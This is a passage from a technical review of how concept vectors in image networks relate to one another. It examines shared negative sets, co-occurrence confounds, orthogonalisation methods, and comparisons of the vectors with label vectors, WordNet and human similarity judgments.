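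The new negatives also changed which concepts had similar vectors. "Regular vascular structures" had a cosine of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and a zero or negative cosine with every other concept. Other opposed pairs were often the most similar too. Nicolson and colleagues had expected opposed concepts to have negative cosines, or at least to be less similar to each other than to other concepts. When they went back to random negatives, opposed pairs no longer tended to be the most similar.

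They suspect that the shared negative set is responsible, and conclude that neither group of clinical CAVs can support meaningful TCAV scores. Their expectation about opposites is debatable. Regular and irregular vascular structures are both vascular structures, and a hierarchy of meanings like WordNet's would put them side by side. A network that gave them similar vectors for that reason would be preserving similarity. However, a shared negative set can produce a positive cosine whether or not the two concepts have anything in common.

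### What a shared negative set does

The effect is easiest to see for vectors that are differences of averages. Let a and b be the average activations for two concepts, and let n be the average for a negative set that both use. The concept vectors are a − n and b − n, so both contain −n. If a, b and n scatter independently and by the same amount around a common point in a space with many dimensions, they will be about equally far from each other. They then form a nearly equilateral triangle, so the angle between the two concept vectors is about 60 degrees and their cosine similarity is about 0.5.

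The points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) give an exact example. If the third is the negative average, the two concept vectors are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). Their dot product is 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is 1/2. The same averages gave −0.5 in the colour example because the negative set there was a mixture of all three, although the first two concepts were the same.

In algebra, if each concept average has variance s² around the common point and the negative average has variance t², the expected dot product of the two concept vectors is t² and the expected squared length of each is s² + t². The cosine is then about

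t² / (s² + t²)

If all the scatter comes from the limited number of pictures, this reduces to k / (k + N), where k is the number of positive examples for each concept and N is the number of shared negatives. Two concept vectors made from different sets of 70 random pictures, with the same 70 negatives, should therefore have a cosine near 0.5, even though neither set represents a concept. With 630 shared negatives, the expected cosine falls to 0.1.

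More pictures won't remove the effect if the negative set is itself unusual. Lesions without vascular structures may differ from other lesions in size, colour or type of disease, and both vascular CAVs would then point away from those features. The CAVs for a different family, such as streaks, have a different "absent" set and point away from different features. This would explain why the two vascular concepts stand out from the rest.

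The observed cosine of 0.11 is far below 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues used classifiers, not averages, and with accuracies of 60 to 75 per cent their normals were probably noisy, which pulls cosines towards zero. They also compared only CAVs trained with different draws of negatives, which removes some of the scatter the CAVs would otherwise share. The remaining similarity could come from the general character of lesions without vessels, the visible vessels in both positive sets, or both. Using a different sample of lesions without vessels for each concept would not separate these explanations, but using negative lesions that match the positive ones in everything except their vessels would come closer.

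Many newer methods use the same arithmetic because they work with averages directly. *FastCAV* (2025) takes the average activation of the concept pictures and subtracts the average of the concept and random pictures combined. The combined average lies on the line between the concept average and the random average, so the result points in the same direction as a − n.

Drawing new negatives for every concept avoids the shared term but adds noise. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) notes that a CAV depends on which random pictures are in the negative set and on chance in the training of the classifier. Another option, common in language models, is to centre the concept vectors by subtracting their average. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* does this for 201 mathematical concepts, because vectors built against a single baseline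 collection of texts share a large component. By the formula for exclusive colours, centring 201 vectors brings their average cosine to about −1/200, which is negligible, but with only three concepts it would be −0.5.

### The normal or the difference of averages

The two ways of making a concept vector can give very different cosines, even with the same pictures. Haufe and colleagues (2014) explained why in work on brain scans, and *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) applied the argument to CAVs. A classifier has to separate two groups as well as it can, so its weights depend on both the concept and everything else that makes activations vary, which Pahde and colleagues call distractors.

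Suppose a layer has two units, and striped pictures raise the first by 1 on average but don't affect the second. The difference of averages is (1, 0). Suppose both units also rise and fall with the picture's brightness, so that their noise has a correlation of 0.8. If the second unit is high, brightness has probably raised the first too. A good classifier corrects for this by subtracting 0.8 times the second unit from the first, so its normal is (1, −0.8).

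The general formula, from linear discriminant analysis, is

w = Σ⁻¹ (m₊ − m₋)

where m₊ and m₋ are the averages of the two groups and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. In the example Σ has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. Now take a second concept, "dotted", which raises only the second unit. Here are both concepts under both methods, up to length:

| | Striped | Dotted | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
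| Difference of averages | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Classifier normal | (1, −0.8) | (−0.8, 1) | −0.98 |

The concepts are unrelated by one method and nearly opposite by the other. The discrepancy can also go the other way. If the differences of averages are (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), their cosine is 0.98, but the normals are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of zero. Both answers are valid, since the normal is better for detecting a concept, while the difference of averages shows how activations change when the concept is present.

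Pahde and colleagues recommend pattern-based CAVs for questions about how a concept changes the activations. This method predicts each unit's activation from the label, rather than the label from the activations. For yes-or-no labels, the result is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept.

They tested this on pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept, because the change in activation between the two pictures gives the true direction. For example, they added a timestamp to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and exchanged the parts of computer-drawn birds. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, and for all three datasets, the difference of averages had a higher cosine with the true direction than the classifier normal did, although the normal was better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without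 it. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a CAV points the right way. Nicolson and colleagues' clinical CAVs, however, were inaccurate and apparently did not point the right way either.

Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, tried a third construction, which pairs activations on either side of the border between two concepts and looks for the vector most nearly parallel to the differences within those pairs. Walker used it to find vectors from one digit to another in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The cosines between vectors leading to 0 varied more with this method than with CAVs. The vector from 7 to 0 was similar to the one from 9 but not to the one from 6. Walker finds this plausible because turning a 6 into a 0 is a different operation from turning a 7 into a 0.

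The vectors to 0 all share an endpoint, so the equilateral triangle argument applies here too, and the natural baseline for their cosines is 0.5, not zero. Walker also checked whether the vector from 3 to 2 plus the vector from 2 to 1 is close to the vector from 3 to 1. Boundary vectors passed this test more often than CAVs. Plain differences of averages would always pass, because (m₁ − m₂) + (m₂ − m₃) = m₁ − m₃ for any three points. Passing is a sign that a construction behaves like subtraction, and has little to do with meaning.

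### Beards and neckties

Differences of averages have a weakness of their own, which is that they absorb whatever tends to accompany the concept. Take a layer that records two attributes separately, adding (1, 0) to the activation if a picture contains something red and (0, 1) if it contains a triangle. Each attribute is present in half of the pictures, and the correlation between them is ρ. Triangles then appear in a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the red pictures and (1 − ρ)/2 of the others, which is a difference of ρ. The difference of averages for "red" is therefore (1, ρ), and for "triangle" it is (ρ, 1). Their cosine is

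2ρ / (1 + ρ²)

A correlation of only 0.5 already gives a cosine of 0.8, even though the layer keeps the two attributes perfectly separate. A classifier would do better here, because as long as some red things aren't triangles and some triangles aren't red, the direction (1, 0) separates red pictures from the rest without error and (1, ρ) has no advantage. This may be why Nicolson and colleagues, who used classifiers, found only a small cosine in their second dataset. The third dataset had no such exceptions for a classifier to learn from.

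*Probing the Probes* (2025) includes differences of averages among its alternatives to classifiers, because classifiers tend to pick up spurious correlations. Classifiers do have this problem, but the red triangles show that averages can be worse. In their argument, Pahde and colleagues assume that the distractors are unrelated to the concept's label, which is false when the concept usually appears alongside another.

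Real photographs violate it very often. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) computed differences of averages for the 40 attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Their matrix of cosines has much the same blocks as the matrix of correlations between the labels. Attributes that mostly appear on men, such as beard, moustache and necktie, have similar vectors, as do high cheekbones, smiling and a slightly open mouth. Moustache and make-up rarely appear together, and their vectors point in opposite directions.

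The cosines don't separate beard and moustache, which are similar in meaning, from beard and necktie, which are not, because both pairs often appear on the same people. Testing only beard and moustache against human ratings would miss this problem, since the vectors would agree with the ratings.

The overlap is visible in pictures edited with the vectors. Erogullari and colleagues used a generative model that turns portraits into vectors and vectors back into portraits. When they added the vector for "necktie" to each portrait's vector, the new portraits had neckties, but some also had moustaches and glasses.

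### Forcing concept vectors apart

If unwanted overlap comes from the data, the network can be designed to remove it. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) did this in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* by replacing one of the network's normalisation steps with a module that shifts the activations to an average of zero, then rescales and mixes the units until they are uncorrelated and vary equally. A rotation then lines up each chosen concept with its own axis while preserving those properties.

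Their reason was that ordinary latent spaces can make unrelated concepts look alike. If all activations cluster far from the origin, the vectors to any two of them are nearly parallel. For instance, the points (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Centring the activations at zero fixes this, but if they form a long, thin cloud, two unrelated groups towards the same end can still have a large cosine.

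Chen and colleagues measured this with pictures of seven kinds of object. In a standard ResNet-18, the average cosine between pictures of different kinds was around 0.74. This was 0.94 of the similarity between pictures of the same kind, so whether two pictures showed the same kind of object made little difference to their cosine. With the new module, the average cosine fell to 0.05 and the ratio to 0.35. Accuracy at recognising scenes changed by less than one percentage point in all four networks they tried. These cosines compare pictures rather than concept vectors, but they show how high the general level can be in an uncentred layer.

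The concept axes are at right angles by construction, so every pair of concepts has a cosine of exactly zero. "Dog" is as far from "cat" as it is from "car", which leaves no ranking of similarities to compare with WordNet or human ratings. An axis can still mix its concept with other features. When Chen and colleagues put the module in the second layer, the pictures that scored highest on the "airplane" axis mostly showed a white or grey object on a blue background. Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, attribute this to the module fitting each axis to the average of its example pictures, which for aeroplanes includes a lot of sky.

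Erogullari and colleagues left the network alone and adjusted the vectors. They stacked the unit-length concept vectors as the rows of a matrix C, so that CCᵀ is the table of cosines, and added the penalty

‖CCᵀ − I‖²

to the usual training objective. I is the identity matrix, so the penalty is zero only when all the vectors are at right angles. Within 300 rounds of training the vectors were almost or completely orthogonal, and on average they detected their concepts only slightly less well than before. "Pale skin" gained the most accuracy and "young" lost the most. The revised vector for "necktie" added neckties to portraits without the moustaches and glasses.

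They also tested removing concept vectors from a network's activations. They put a timestamp on 40 per cent of the pictures of blond people and on 0.5 per cent of the others, and often added a white box to the pictures with timestamps. The network learned to use the timestamp as a shortcut. Removing the original timestamp vector improved accuracy a little on pictures with timestamps but greatly reduced it on clean ones. Removing the orthogonal version worked well on both.

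Orthogonal vectors are clearly useful for editing, but their cosines don't measure similarity, because the penalty treats all overlap as an error. It pushes "beard" away from "moustache" just as it pushes "beard" away from "necktie". The orthogonal vectors also detect their concepts about as well as the originals, so the same images and network can yield either a cosine matrix that looks meaningful or one that is zero for every pair of different concepts.

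Zhou and Gerych tried to remove only the overlap that comes from co-occurrence. They embedded photographs of objects with a vision-language model, which is trained to match pictures with captions, and had a language model label each photograph for 256 concepts. They then fitted the embeddings to all the labels at once. In the red triangle example, this joint regression gives (1, 0) for "red" and (0, 1) for "triangle" however strongly the two are correlated, provided the correlation isn't perfect.

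The root mean square of all the cosines, used to summarise the overlap between concepts, was 0.171 for differences of averages and 0.111 for joint regression on the same embeddings. Squaring these gives 0.029 and 0.012, so controlling for the other labels removed more than half of the average squared cosine. By this measure, most of the overlap in the original vectors came from concepts appearing together in the photographs.

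However, joint regression may also remove real similarity. Suppose the activation for a dog is the sum of a component shared by all animals, (1, 0, 0), and one specific to dogs, (0, 1, 0), while a cat has the same shared component plus its own, (0, 0, 1). The resulting vectors, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), have a cosine of 0.5. If "animal" is also a label, the regression assigns the shared component to it, leaving (0, 1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 0, 1) for "cat", with a cosine of zero. The regression controls for "animal", which always accompanies "dog", just as it controls for the sky behind an aeroplane.

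Zhou and Gerych wanted concepts that add up cleanly, not ones that preserve similarity. They first merged synonyms, then trained an extra layer on top of the embeddings to push the regression vectors further apart. This raised the share of searches that found the right picture in the top five, using a sum of ten attributes, from 57 to 73 per cent. The vectors became somewhat worse at detecting single concepts, with their score falling from 0.907 to 0.868 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The overlap between vectors fell to 0.057, just below the 0.0625 of random directions in the 256 dimensions they used.

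## Bird attributes: a check against known relations

In the portraits that Erogullari and colleagues studied, concept vectors overlapped where the labels did, and they aimed to remove that overlap. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, treat such overlap as a property good concept vectors should have. Birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails, so the vectors for "grey wing" and "grey tail" should be close. Raman and colleagues tested whether several kinds of concept vector captured such relations, and two popular kinds mostly did not.

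### Four kinds of vector

Raman and colleagues made CAVs from the image network VGG16, using three randomly chosen reference concepts for the negative examples.

They also used vectors from concept embedding models, which grew out of concept bottleneck models. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts such as "grey wing" from a picture, then predicts the species from those concept predictions alone. Someone who notices a wrong concept prediction can correct it, and the model then predicts the species again. A concept embedding model (CEM) works the same way but represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. As Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) explain in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, it computes one vector c⁺ for the concept being present, another vector c⁻ for its being absent, and a probability p that it is present. It then mixes them:

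c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

The model joins the mixed vectors for all concepts end to end, and a final classifier predicts the species from the result. Each concept's mixed vector differs from picture to picture, so Raman and colleagues averaged it over the training pictures that show the concept.

The other two kinds use only the labels, not the pictures. Concept2Vec applies word2vec's skip-gram method to concepts, learning to tell whether two concepts come from the same picture. A label vector has one entry per training picture, which is 1 if the picture has the concept and 0 if it doesn't. Raman and colleagues use label vectors as the standard for the other three.

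### Counting shared neighbours

To compare two sets of vectors, they list each concept's nearest neighbours in both sets and calculate the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Suppose the nearest neighbours of "grey wing" are grey back, grey tail and grey belly in one set, and grey back, grey tail and striped wing in the other. The overlap is then 2/3. The score for the whole set is the average over all concepts. They used this overlap to define four measures:

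- Stability is the overlap between two sets made with different random seeds.
- Robustness is the overlap between a set made from the original data and one made from slightly altered data. The alteration flips 1 per cent of the labels and adds random noise to the pictures.
- Responsiveness is 1 minus the overlap after replacing all labels and pixels with random values. A high score means that the neighbours changed, as they should.
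- Faithfulness is the overlap with a reference set that describes each concept by its effect on the final predictions. For "white head", the entry for pigeons adds up the model's predictions of "pigeon" over all pictures with a white head, and subtracts the same sum over all other pictures.

### Digits, birds and X-rays

The easiest test used handwritten digits in which each digit always had its own colour. The nearest neighbour of each digit should therefore be its colour, and vice versa. This held for every concept with CAVs, Concept2Vec and label vectors. With CEM vectors, it held for an average of 87 per cent of concepts over three runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points. Those figures fit two runs at or near 100 per cent and one at 60 or 65, so one bad run probably lowered the average.

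The main test used CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and head pattern. Another used the chest X-ray collection CheXpert, with 13 medical findings as concepts. Both tests compared lists of three neighbours. Random lists would score 3/111 for the birds and 3/12 for the X-rays, as shown in the last row of the table.

| Vectors | Birds: faithfulness | Birds: robustness | Birds: stability | X-rays: faithfulness | X-rays: robustness | X-rays: stability |
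| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAVs | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| CEM | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Concept2Vec | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Labels | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Random lists | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each time Raman and colleagues repeated the training on the bird data, the neighbours of the CAVs and CEM vectors changed almost entirely. The faithfulness of these vectors was two to three times chance, so they retained only a trace of the known relations. On the X-rays, the faithfulness scores were much closer together, and even the label vectors reached only 0.52.

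Responsiveness doesn't distinguish the methods, because all four kinds of vector scored close to what lists of random neighbours would score (0.97 on the birds and 0.75 on the X-rays).

The fourth dataset, dSprites, consists of drawings of simple shapes that vary in size, orientation and position. No kind of vector did well on it. Label vectors had a robustness of only 0.19, compared with 0.40 for CAVs. Raman and colleagues point out that the concepts in dSprites are only weakly correlated. Many of them are presumably about equally close to one another, so a few flipped labels can change which ones rank as closest.

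Raman and colleagues also grouped the bird vectors by similarity. One group of label vectors contained white breast, white underpart and white belly. An example group from the CAVs mixed small head, white breast, grey crown and striped tail. They saw no pattern in the CEM vectors either, though four of the seven attributes in their example group are yellow parts.

### Why the neighbours changed

The stability and robustness comparisons are uneven. Calculating label vectors involves no randomness, so their stability is always 1. Neither label vectors nor Concept2Vec uses the images, so the noise in the robustness test could affect only CAVs and CEM vectors. That noise had a standard deviation of 50, which is large if pixel values ran from 0 to 255, as they usually do.

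Comparing only the top three of 111 neighbours is also a strict test. Suppose a method always placed the same ten grey attributes closest to "grey wing", but in random order. Its stability would be only 0.3, about the same as Concept2Vec's. But CAVs and CEM vectors scored far lower. The robustness of the CAVs was below chance: on average, fewer than two of their 336 neighbours stayed the same, whereas random lists would share about nine. Noise alone wouldn't push the overlap below chance, so something systematic may have affected these vectors.

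The three reference concepts probably help make the CAVs unstable, because a new random seed can select different references and so change the direction. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* proves that, when the negatives are random pictures from the training data, the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of negatives. Adding pictures of the same three concepts would not reduce the variance in this way, since the choice of concepts would still be random. Erogullari and colleagues instead used all pictures without the attribute as negatives and took differences of averages, and their cosines did follow co-occurrence. The failure on the birds may therefore come more from how Raman and colleagues made the CAVs than from what the network had learned.

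CEM vectors have a different problem. Little in their training makes the vectors of two concepts comparable, because each concept has its own layer for producing its vectors, and the final classifier has separate weights for each concept's part of the input. For example, "white breast" and "white belly" might both have the vector (1, 2), with the model calculating the probability of each concept from the first entry alone. If the layers are linear, we can flip the sign of the second entry in every "white belly" vector, and flip the classifier's weights on that entry to match, without changing the model's predictions. But the cosine between the two concepts falls from 1 to −0.6.

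This shows that training permits such differences, but not that they explain the scores. The coloured digits show that CEM vectors of related concepts can end up close together, but a CEM could use the relation between white breasts and white bellies without giving them similar vectors. Vectors for the same concept don't have this problem, because one layer produces them all. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik found meaningful structure among such vectors. For example, within the vectors for "contains vegetables", a CEM may separate pictures with onions from pictures with carrots, although its training labels don't mention either.

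### What the standard measures

Raman and colleagues chose label vectors as the standard on the assumption that "similar concepts frequently co-occur". But concepts can co-occur without having similar meanings, as their coloured digits show. If every 2 is green, the correct neighbour of "2" is "green" because the dataset's creator paired them. Vectors that preserved meaning would place "2" near "3" and "green" near "blue", and would score zero. They also mention that patients with lung lesions tend to be on support devices, although a lesion is not similar to a device.

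The bird attributes are less clear-cut. "White breast" and "white belly" appear together and are similar in meaning, since both describe white plumage on the front of the bird. But "white belly" is also similar to "black belly", which describes the same part, and the two rarely appear together. Standards such as WordNet or human ratings don't depend on co-occurrence in the pictures, so they could capture that similarity.

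The labels don't even reliably record what appears together in each picture. The 112 attributes come from a processed version of CUB in which all pictures of a species get the same labels, decided by majority vote. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that these labels match the original annotations of individual pictures only about 82 per cent of the time. For example, the species label may include a leg colour when the legs are hidden, or ignore differences between males and females. If Raman and colleagues kept the species labels, as is usual, their label vectors describe which species share attributes.

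In that case, the faithfulness measure is also close to circular. The training set has about 24 pictures per species. With a perfect classifier, the reference vector for a concept would have an entry of 24 for each species with the attribute and −24 for each species without it. The label vector would have 24 ones for each species with the attribute and 24 zeros for each species without it. For both kinds of vector, the distance between two concepts would depend only on how many species have one attribute but not the other, so both would rank the distances in the same order. The label vectors' score of 0.73 would then mostly measure the classifier's mistakes, along with ties between neighbours, and would not be independent evidence that label vectors are a good standard.

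### Filling in missing attributes

Raman and colleagues also used the vectors to estimate missing attribute values. Suppose an expert enters the correct values for a bird's wing, body and head, but not for its tail. For each unknown attribute, their algorithm finds the known attributes with the closest vectors and averages their values. If the nearest known neighbours of "grey tail" are "grey wing" and "grey back", and the bird has both, the algorithm estimates that "grey tail" is present too. It then combines this estimate with the model's own prediction, taking into account how similar the neighbours are.

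They tested this on a CEM for birds by revealing between 0 and 28 groups of attributes, each a set of alternatives such as the possible wing colours. Label vectors improved the accuracy of species predictions when between 20 and 80 per cent of the groups were known. With CAVs or CEM vectors, accuracy was up to 10 per cent lower than with no filling in. A CEM trained for 50 rounds did better with label vectors than one trained for 100 rounds without them. Label vectors also generally helped on the coloured digits and on dSprites, but on the X-rays even the expert's corrections made little difference.

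This task requires information about which attributes occur together. A white belly makes a white breast more likely, and label vectors contain that information directly. Similarity in meaning can be misleading, because copying the value of "white belly" to the similar attribute "black belly" would usually be wrong. Revealing whole groups at once avoids that mistake, but the task still doesn't reward similarity in meaning for its own sake.

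The species labels also make the task easier, because each species has a unique list of attributes and can be identified from the complete list. When Saralajew and colleagues instead trained classifiers on the original annotations of single pictures, the best one identified only 37.5 per cent of the birds. The gains from label vectors may be much smaller for an expert who enters what is visible in a photograph.

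### Newer models

Raman and colleagues noted that newer models might have better vectors, but no one seems to have published a replication that applies their four measures to those models. Later work has mostly built the relations between concepts into the model. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) models the correlations between concepts explicitly, so correcting one concept also updates related ones. This made corrections considerably more effective. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) spreads each correction through a learned network of related concepts, with a similar benefit. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lets the designer specify relations, including which concepts exclude each other. These results support the claim that relations between concepts are useful, but they don't depend on related concepts having similar vectors.

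Researchers also disagree about whether a concept's representation should contain information about other concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) treats such information as a form of leakage. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri et al., 2026) evaluates CEMs and four other supervised models on five properties, none of which compares the vectors of different concepts. One property, purity, measures how much better the best predictor of a concept is than the second best. If white breasts and white bellies nearly always appear together, the predictor for one will also predict the other well, which lowers the score even when both predictors are perfect.

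Pictures that break up the usual combinations of attributes would help to separate co-occurrence from meaning. *SUB* (2025) provides 38,400 synthetic pictures of birds from CUB species, each with one attribute replaced. It tests whether models detect the replacement, but researchers could also use such pictures as a probe dataset to check whether "grey wing" and "grey tail" still get similar vectors when grey wings appear with tails of every colour.

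## Image classes compared with WordNet and human judgments

Label vectors are a weak standard because they come from the same collection of pictures as the concept vectors, while WordNet and human judgments come from outside it. Researchers can easily apply WordNet to image networks because ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train many image classifiers, takes its classes from WordNet.

### Distances in WordNet

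The entries in WordNet's hierarchy are groups of synonyms called synsets. The simplest distance between two synsets is the number of links on the shortest path between them. In the shortened hierarchy from the discussion of Net2Vec, dog and cat both sit directly under carnivore, so they are two links apart. The path from dog to car goes up to entity and back down, which takes six links. Path similarity is 1/(number of links + 1), so it is 1/3 for dog and cat and 1/7 for dog and car.

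This treats every link as an equal step, although a link near the top of the hierarchy usually covers a much bigger difference than one between a dog and a breed of dog. Wu and Palmer's measure takes depth into account:

2 × depth of the closest shared ancestor / (depth of a + depth of b)

If entity has depth 1, carnivore has depth 3, and dog, cat and car each have depth 4, the score is 6/8 = 0.75 for dog and cat, and 2/8 = 0.25 for dog and car.

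Some WordNet similarity measures also use word frequencies. Resnik's measure scores two nouns as −log p, where p is the chance that a noun picked at random from a large text names something under their closest shared ancestor. A rarer ancestor gives a higher score. If the closest shared ancestor is "entity", which includes every noun, the score is −log 1, or zero.

### A thousand classes in GoogLeNet

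*Extracting Visual Patterns from Deep Learning Representations* (Garcia-Gasulla, Ayguadé and colleagues, 2015) compared such measures with vectors from GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier. GoogLeNet had learned to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes from labeled images, without any information about how WordNet relates the classes.

The network produced over a million activations for each of 20,000 photographs, taken from 27 convolutional layers. Each class vector is the average of the activations for that class's 11 to 32 photographs, with each layer's part then normalised separately so that all layers count equally. The method uses no negative set, so the vectors probably share a large common component. This matters less here than in other studies because the test uses only the order of the cosines.

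For each class, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues ranked the other classes by cosine similarity and by WordNet similarity, then computed the rank correlation between the two lists. The average correlation over the 1,000 classes was between 0.44 and 0.49, depending on which of nine versions of WordNet similarity they used. They call this correlation strong, but a single broad distinction between classes could produce it.

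Suppose 400 of the classes are living things, and WordNet ranks all of them as closer to "beagle" than any of the other 600. Now imagine a network that separates living things from everything else perfectly but orders the classes at random within each group. If p is the share of living things, the expected rank correlation for "beagle" is

3p(1 − p) = 3 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.72

This network would be as likely to place "beagle" near "mushroom" as near "poodle", yet its correlation is well above 0.49. Real WordNet rankings are less tidy, but the average correlation can't show that the vectors reproduce the finer order. Correlations among the animals alone would be more informative. The reported figures are also slightly inflated, because Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues chose the type of average and the normalisation that agreed best with WordNet.

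Their two-dimensional map of the distances between classes gives some evidence of finer structure. The 118 kinds of dog formed a recognisable cluster, even though the labels didn't indicate that a Chihuahua and a husky are both dogs. Wheeled vehicles were more spread out, but all except the snowmobile fell in the same quarter of the map. A visible gap separated living things from nearly everything else. Gu and Tresp (2020), in *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks*, found similar clusters in VGG16 with a different kind of class vector, which records how often each unit is active instead of how strongly.

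Some of the mistakes on the map seem to come from co-occurrence. Snorkels and dog sleds landed among the living things, and photographs of them usually include a swimmer or dogs.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also tried subtracting one class vector from another, replacing negative entries with zero, and looked up the nearest class:

| Subtraction | Nearest class |
| --- | --- |
| horse cart − sorrel horse | rickshaw |
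| church − mosque | bell cote |
| mosque − church | stupa |
| polar bear − brown bear | kuvasz (a white dog) |
| giant panda − brown bear | skunk |

After the skunk, the classes nearest to panda minus brown bear were the Angora rabbit, the football and the indri (a lemur). A panda and a football share little except black and white patches, so if the subtraction isolates anything, it is a colour pattern. As with grass plus blue minus green, these are a few chosen examples with no accuracy rate. In the final version of the paper (December 2016), Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues report that they could not get meaningful results from the arithmetic.

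### A hierarchy built from CLIP

In *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) built a hierarchy from concept vectors. They used CLIP, a family of models trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Their ten concepts were the classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of aeroplanes, ships, cars, trucks, birds, cats, dogs, deer, horses and frogs.

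Each concept vector was CLIP's vector for a phrase such as "a photo of a cat". A clustering algorithm merged the closest vectors, then the closest groups, until all the concepts were in one tree. Each group's vector was the average of its members' vectors, and the group was named after the closest term from a list of related concepts.

The test of the tree classified each picture by starting at the top and always following the branch whose vector was closest to the picture's. With the largest CLIP model, this was right 92 per cent of the time, while comparing each picture directly with the ten class vectors was right 95 per cent of the time. With the smallest model and class names alone, without "a photo of", the figures were 46 and 70 per cent. One tree from the smallest model first separated vehicles from the rest and then split objects by whether they were "meat".

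A tree can classify images accurately without matching human ideas, although Keser and colleagues treat high accuracy as a sign of a match. Suppose the ten class vectors are at right angles to one another and every image lies exactly along the vector for its class. At each fork, the image then has a positive cosine with the branch that contains its class and a cosine of zero with the other, so classification is perfect even if the tree pairs frogs with trucks.

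They also checked CLIP against an outside hierarchy, an existing tree of the ten classes. They named the tree's branching points using WordNet or GPT-4 and put those names before the class name, as in "animal, pet, cat". If CLIP's vectors matched the hierarchy, the extra words should not have lowered accuracy. With the largest model, accuracy fell from 95 per cent to 52 per cent with the WordNet names and to 54 per cent with the GPT-4 names.

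CLIP mostly misclassified the classes whose added names included technical terms, such as "non-mammalian vertebrate". Keser and colleagues conclude that what CLIP has learned either conflicts with these parts of the hierarchy or doesn't include them. A simpler possible explanation is that hardly any captions contain such phrases, so adding one moves the text vector away from the image vectors. If so, the drop in accuracy is weak evidence about whether CLIP places "frog" correctly relative to "bird". Comparing the only 45 cosines between the ten classes with WordNet distances would have been a more direct test.

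### Picking the odd one out

WordNet reflects one group of editors' view of how concepts are related. To find out what people in general consider similar, psychologists often use the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the others. The remaining two are the pair that person considers most similar. Unlike ratings out of 10, these choices don't depend on how each person uses a scale.

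A researcher finds a network's odd one out among three pictures by computing the cosine between each pair of activations. The pair with the highest cosine counts as the most similar, and the remaining picture is the odd one out. If the cosines are 0.7 for cat and dog, 0.3 for dog and candelabra, and 0.2 for cat and candelabra, the candelabra is the odd one out.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used 1.46 million human choices from THINGS, a collection with one picture for each of 1,854 kinds of object. People disagree about sets such as knife, table and candelabra, so the best possible predictor would match only about 67 per cent of the choices.

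Networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately also tended to do better on sets of three built from category labels, but accuracy had almost no relation to agreement with people's similarity judgments (a correlation of 0.10). A network's training data and training objective affected this agreement, while its size and design made little difference.

Muttenthaler and colleagues then used part of the human choices to fit a matrix W, which they applied to the activations before comparing them. Such a matrix changes the cosines, as stretching the gender axis did in the toy word embedding. On objects left out of the fitting, networks trained on pictures with text, or on one very large labelled collection, now matched people's choices 60 to 61.5 per cent of the time. The matrix also improved agreement with two other sets of judgments, in which people arranged pictures on a screen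 by similarity. Much of the information behind people's choices was therefore already in the activations, but the ordinary cosine gave it the wrong weight.

Networks agreed well with people when the two objects people judged similar were both animals or both food, and poorly when both were related to sport or royalty, especially if the networks were trained only on ImageNet. People group a ball with a helmet because both belong to a sport, even though they look quite different. That is closer to relatedness than to similarity in the strict sense of SimLex-999, so the odd-one-out task isn't a pure measure of similarity either.

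### Retraining networks on human similarity

In the 2025 study that tested people and networks at three levels of abstraction, Muttenthaler and colleagues also tried to bring the networks closer to people. Fitting a whole network to THINGS risks overfitting because the collection has so few pictures, so they worked in three steps:

1. They fitted a linear map to the activations of one large model so that its similarities matched the human choices in THINGS. This model became the teacher.
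2. They sorted ImageNet photographs into clusters with the teacher's vectors, and made sets of three with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher supplied a probability for each possible answer.
3. They retrained other networks to reproduce those probabilities.

The table shows percentage agreement with the majority of human participants. The last column shows how often one participant agreed with the majority of the others.

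| What the choice depends on | Before | After | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadly different categories | 36–57 | 66–69 | 62 |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 46–63 | 59–63 | 66 |
| A category boundary | 70–94 | up to 93 | 89 |

Before retraining, DINOv1 scored 63 per cent on fine distinctions, while all the other networks scored below 58. The retrained networks could score higher than people because individuals often disagree with the majority.

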